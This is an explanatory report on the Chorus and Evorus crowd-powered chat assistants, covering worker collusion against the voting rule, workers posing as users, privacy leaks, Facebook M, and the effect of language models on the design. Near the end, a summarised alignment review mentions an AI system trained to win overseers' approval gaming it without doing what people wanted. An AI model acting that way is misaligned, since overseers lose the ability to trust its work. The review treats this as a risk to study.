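Some workers also pried into users' personal details. One asked for a user's real name and falsely claimed, "we need to verify your name." The team thought most personal questions were well meant, but Huang warned in the dissertation that workers could use the same approach to collect birthdates or the answers to security questions.

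Huang proposed written rules on what workers could ask and how they should handle personal information. It was unclear how anyone could enforce such rules on Mechanical Turk, so Huang's alternative was to use in-house workers, whom the operator could train and monitor.

### Spam and collusion

Ordinary spam was a smaller problem. In the first month, 95.2% of workers had at least 60% of their proposed messages accepted, and the team found only a few spammers among the rest. These spammers wrote things like "yeah" and "It suits you best," which other workers often did not approve. Spammers who upvoted nearly everything did more harm, because users then received many messages at once. Spammers also filled the fact board, which had no voting. One worker posted the letter "a" 50 times and "d" 30 times.

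Later, some workers began joining the same conversations and upvoting each other's messages. One user in Sunnyvale, California, asked for something to do that night. Three workers sent messages such as "woww," "ANY GAMES" and "NIGHT PARTY ANYBODY HERE," while a fourth tried to vote them down. The user eventually threatened to reject their work and block their accounts. Only the project team could do that, so the user was probably one of the researchers.

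The acceptance rule made this possible. If *k* of the *n* workers in a conversation collude and everyone else downvotes, the message still goes out when

k − 0.5 × (n − k) ≥ 0.4 × n

which simplifies to k ≥ 0.6 × n. With five workers, three colluders are enough: their three upvotes minus two half-weight downvotes make 2, exactly the threshold. If downvotes had counted in full, the total would have been 1, and it would have taken four colluders to overcome the last honest worker. Halving the weight of downvotes thus gave a bare majority complete control.

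Huang said it took three colluding workers to gain control, but two could often do as much damage, because one could be ready to upvote the other's message before an honest worker had finished reading it.

Workers could also make money by colluding. At the rate paid for waiting time, a junk message earned its writer and two partners a little under three cents in total. The vote bot might have made the problem worse, because its most useful predictor was the share of a worker's messages already accepted in the conversation. Colluders could raise that share for one another, making automatic upvotes more likely, although Huang did not report any case of this.

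Workers told Huang that people could buy extra Mechanical Turk accounts, and that some workers shared a household or were friends offline. Huang suggested checking IP addresses and adding some randomness to worker assignments. An address check might expose one person with three accounts, but not three friends in different homes.

Random assignment depends on having enough workers to choose from. If Evorus drew five workers at random from a pool of 20, a particular group of three would end up together less than 1% of the time. With a pool of eight, that would happen about 18% of the time. Chorus saved money by keeping few spare workers waiting, so random assignment would probably have helped least at quiet times.

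Huang also cited earlier work by Lasecki and others, who had suggested setting the rules of such systems with the risk of manipulation in mind. Evorus, for example, might have required more votes when several workers kept approving one another's messages.

### Workers posing as users

One worker fooled the system by also acting as the user. The team had blocked this worker for sending replies that made little sense, although the user never seemed to mind. The team discovered the connection when the worker asked why they had been blocked, writing from a personal email address that belonged to the user.

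A worker could start a conversation as a user, causing the system to post paid tasks, then accept one of them and collect points for answering their own messages. No real user was harmed, but the project paid for the conversation. Other workers' votes were little help, and user satisfaction would have been a poor check, because a person playing both parts could make a strange reply look welcome.

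The team had encouraged some workers to try the assistant so they would understand it better, and could not verify anyone's identity. Huang again thought in-house workers would reduce the problem.

### Private information

Chorus Bot created a privacy risk by reusing old replies. Workers often repeated a user's details to confirm a request, and other workers had good reason to approve such a message. But if the details included an address, Chorus Bot could later propose the same message to another user. Huang found a few such replies in the collection.

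A worker in the later conversation might notice that the address was out of place, but would already have seen it. Removing personal details before storing a reply was safer. Huang suggested using software that recognizes names and places, or having workers screen the replies, but acknowledged that the software was not always reliable and the workers would be expensive.

Workers could also copy anything a user wrote. Huang proposed having them sign agreements not to keep or share conversations, and mentioned research systems that hid part of the material. One such system, CrowdMask, cut an image into pieces and showed each worker only one. This would be harder with a conversation, since a worker looking for a cat sitter, for example, needs to know where the cat lives.

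Users could harm workers too. One user sent sexual content, hate speech and threats over nearly three sessions, apparently believing that Chorus was a machine. The user apologized after realizing that people were reading the messages. Other users pressed workers for personal details, and some workers gave their names or locations. Huang recommended clear rules for users and software to detect abusive language.

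Most of the workers Huang consulted opposed adding a button for reporting bad workers because they expected spammers to use it against honest ones. The team had instead put its email address on the workers' page. This proved valuable because voting could stop a bad message, but the team needed people to explain what was going on. The honest worker in the Sunnyvale conversation reported the three spammers to the team, and other workers reported the abusive user. The team also learned about the worker who posed as a user through an email.

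### Questions without a shared answer

Voting works best when most workers agree on what a good answer is, and they often did not agree about politics and religion. When a user asked in 2016 who should be the Democratic presidential nominee, the replies were "Bernie Sanders, obviously," then "Bernie!" and then "Hillary Clinton." Another user asked whether the Bible was God's word. One worker gave "this worker's opinion" that God does not exist, and the next reply expressed belief in a God.

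The low threshold made such contradictions more likely. In a conversation with five workers, two could approve one answer and two others its opposite. Under a majority rule, both answers could pass only if a worker voted for both.

Questions about the assistant itself caused similar trouble. One group of workers said it was in the United Kingdom, and another said it was in Florida. When a user asked why its English was so bad, one worker replied that "Crowd 43" spoke Malayalam as a first language.

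Huang suggested detecting subjective topics automatically and changing the workers' page or the voting rule for them, but did not work out how. A written description of the assistant might have settled the questions about its identity. A good rule for politics would be harder to find, because a stricter vote would make the answers more consistent but would still give the user the opinion of three strangers.

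Workers could also agree on the wrong answer. When a user asked about the weather in Georgia, meaning the country, the workers reported the temperature, wind and humidity in the American state. Another user asked for the best tea shop in Oakland, meaning the Pittsburgh neighborhood, and got one in California. Voting could not catch a mistake if every worker made the same assumption, and in both cases the user had to correct the workers.

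### What Huang thought would resist automation

In the position paper *On Automating Conversations*, Huang discussed conversations that this design handled poorly. Negotiation and small talk were hard to assign to a chatbot by topic. Open-ended questions such as "which school should I go to?" were also difficult, because workers might disagree about the answer and had no good way to organize a long discussion.

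The fact board was only a list. Huang's dissertation describes a user who wanted a summary of South Korean politics and the recent impeachment of the country's president. The replies included a sentence about melting permafrost in the middle of long passages about the government. The user asked, "how is permafrost related?" Huang mentioned Mnemo, a later research system in which workers summarized notes and estimated how long each fact would remain true. Better notes would still not determine what a user should value in a school.

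Other difficulties come with delegating a task to anyone. Huang compared hiring an accountant, who can adapt to unusual circumstances, with using tax software, which is cheaper and gives the user more control. A user has to explain what they want, and may not know which details matter. One user asked Chorus to suggest a birthday gift for their mother, but did not mention that she spoke no English until a worker had suggested English books. Explaining a task can also take longer than doing it. In a related experiment, people could sometimes set up automatic rules on a phone faster themselves than by asking workers.

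Huang nevertheless defended the team's approach of starting with Chorus, a system run by people, and adding pieces of automation to it in Evorus. Many earlier projects had instead added human help to a mostly automatic system.

Huang claimed that one advantage of this order was that workers would catch the software's mistakes, but this depended on how well they checked. Workers were a reasonable defense against a chatbot's bad responses, but a much weaker one against other workers who wanted to defeat the system.

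Huang had planned to keep Chorus running as a research platform, hold a contest for outside chatbots, and eventually have more than 1,000 of them contribute replies. But according to *On Automating Conversations*, the deployment ran from 2016 to 2018, so the software had little time to take over more of the work.

### Facebook M, an assistant with hired staff

Huang's usual remedy for dishonest workers was to use in-house staff. Facebook was already doing this with M, an assistant it launched inside Messenger in 2015. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, software drafted a reply and a contractor reviewed it. The contractor sent the draft if it made sense and otherwise wrote a better one, and the software was supposed to learn from the correction.

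Facebook's M resembled Evorus, but one hired person replaced the vote. Facebook knew who its contractors were, so they would have found it much harder to pose as users or control several accounts. They could also do more than Chorus's workers, who sometimes offered to book a restaurant table but rarely got the details they needed from the user. M's contractors booked restaurants and flights, argued with cable companies and, for a while, drew pictures.

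The difficulty was that people reportedly still answered at least 70% of requests. In Evorus, chatbots produced one-eighth of the accepted messages. These figures are not directly comparable, because a single request may take many messages, but both systems still relied on people for most of the work.

Fortune (2015) had warned that the arrangement could not serve Messenger's 700 million users. ITPro's *Facebook bins M, its AI-powered virtual assistant* put M's trial at around 2,000 people in California, while other reports said 10,000. Even at the higher figure, Messenger had 70,000 times as many users as M. Automating 30% of the requests would have made little difference at that scale.

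Facebook closed M on January 19, 2018, three months before the Evorus paper appeared at CHI. The company said it had "learned a lot" about what people wanted from an assistant and would use the lessons elsewhere. It did not cite cost, but the feature it kept is consistent with the explanation that human workers were too expensive. BuzzFeed News reported that this feature, M suggestions, offered prewritten replies and prompts such as sharing one's location, but did not carry out errands.

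### After language models

Language models have removed the main reason for paying people to write replies. A single model can draft an answer about the weather, a restaurant or a salary negotiation, so it matters much less that a negotiation chatbot has no clear topic. People or software must still decide whether the answer is good enough to send.

A language model could do some of this checking better than the vote bot. Given the conversation, a model would have had a good chance of flagging a sentence about permafrost as out of place in a discussion of an impeachment. But it might also have interpreted "Georgia" as the American state, as the workers did.

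The value of a check depends partly on whether the checker has information the writer lacked. Alves and Vermeersch's experiment suggested that asking a model to approve its own reply may add little.

The same problem can arise with human voters, because a crowd worker can now paste a conversation into a language model and ask it what to write or how to vote. This might improve the replies, but it would make the votes less independent. Suppose each worker would wrongly approve a bad reply one time in five. Two workers who judged it separately would both approve it one time in 25. If both followed the same model's advice, and the model made that mistake one time in five, the second vote would add no protection.

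Evorus's payment scheme rewarded agreement, so a worker who used the same language model as everyone else could have expected to earn more. Workers would no longer have needed to know each other to collude.

### Bigham's later work on people and AI

Bigham returned to the relationship between people and AI in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review with 24 authors. Hua Shen led the project and Bigham was one of eight advisers, so the review is better evidence of a position Bigham shared than of Bigham's individual views.

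The review covers 411 papers, mostly published between January 2019 and January 2024. Shen and colleagues mainly argue that researchers too often treat alignment, the effort to make AI follow human intentions and values, as a fixed target that only the AI has to meet. People also change as they use AI. They learn what it does well, trust it more or less, and may change how they work. Shen and colleagues therefore want research on helping people understand, question and adapt to AI, as well as research on making AI follow human values.

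Shen and colleagues warn in their review that an AI system trained to win its overseers' approval may find ways to get it without doing what people wanted. Evorus's spammers had done much the same to get points. Shen and colleagues also found far less work on evaluation involving people than on automatic evaluation, and they recommend interfaces that let groups of people check AI output together. Evorus's voting page was an early example.

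Evorus's workers could usually see when a chatbot had said something foolish, because they understood the conversation better than it did. In their review, Shen and colleagues point out that most studies of people working with AI have assumed a less capable assistant, and they call for ways to check work that people could not do themselves. Adding more voters to check such work would not be enough if none of them could tell a good answer from a bad one. The researchers suggest letting people ask for step-by-step justifications, and using automatic monitors to flag unusual behavior when there is too much for people to watch.

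The review does not discuss Evorus or Chorus, probably because it focuses on papers published from 2019 onward and the Evorus paper appeared in 2018.
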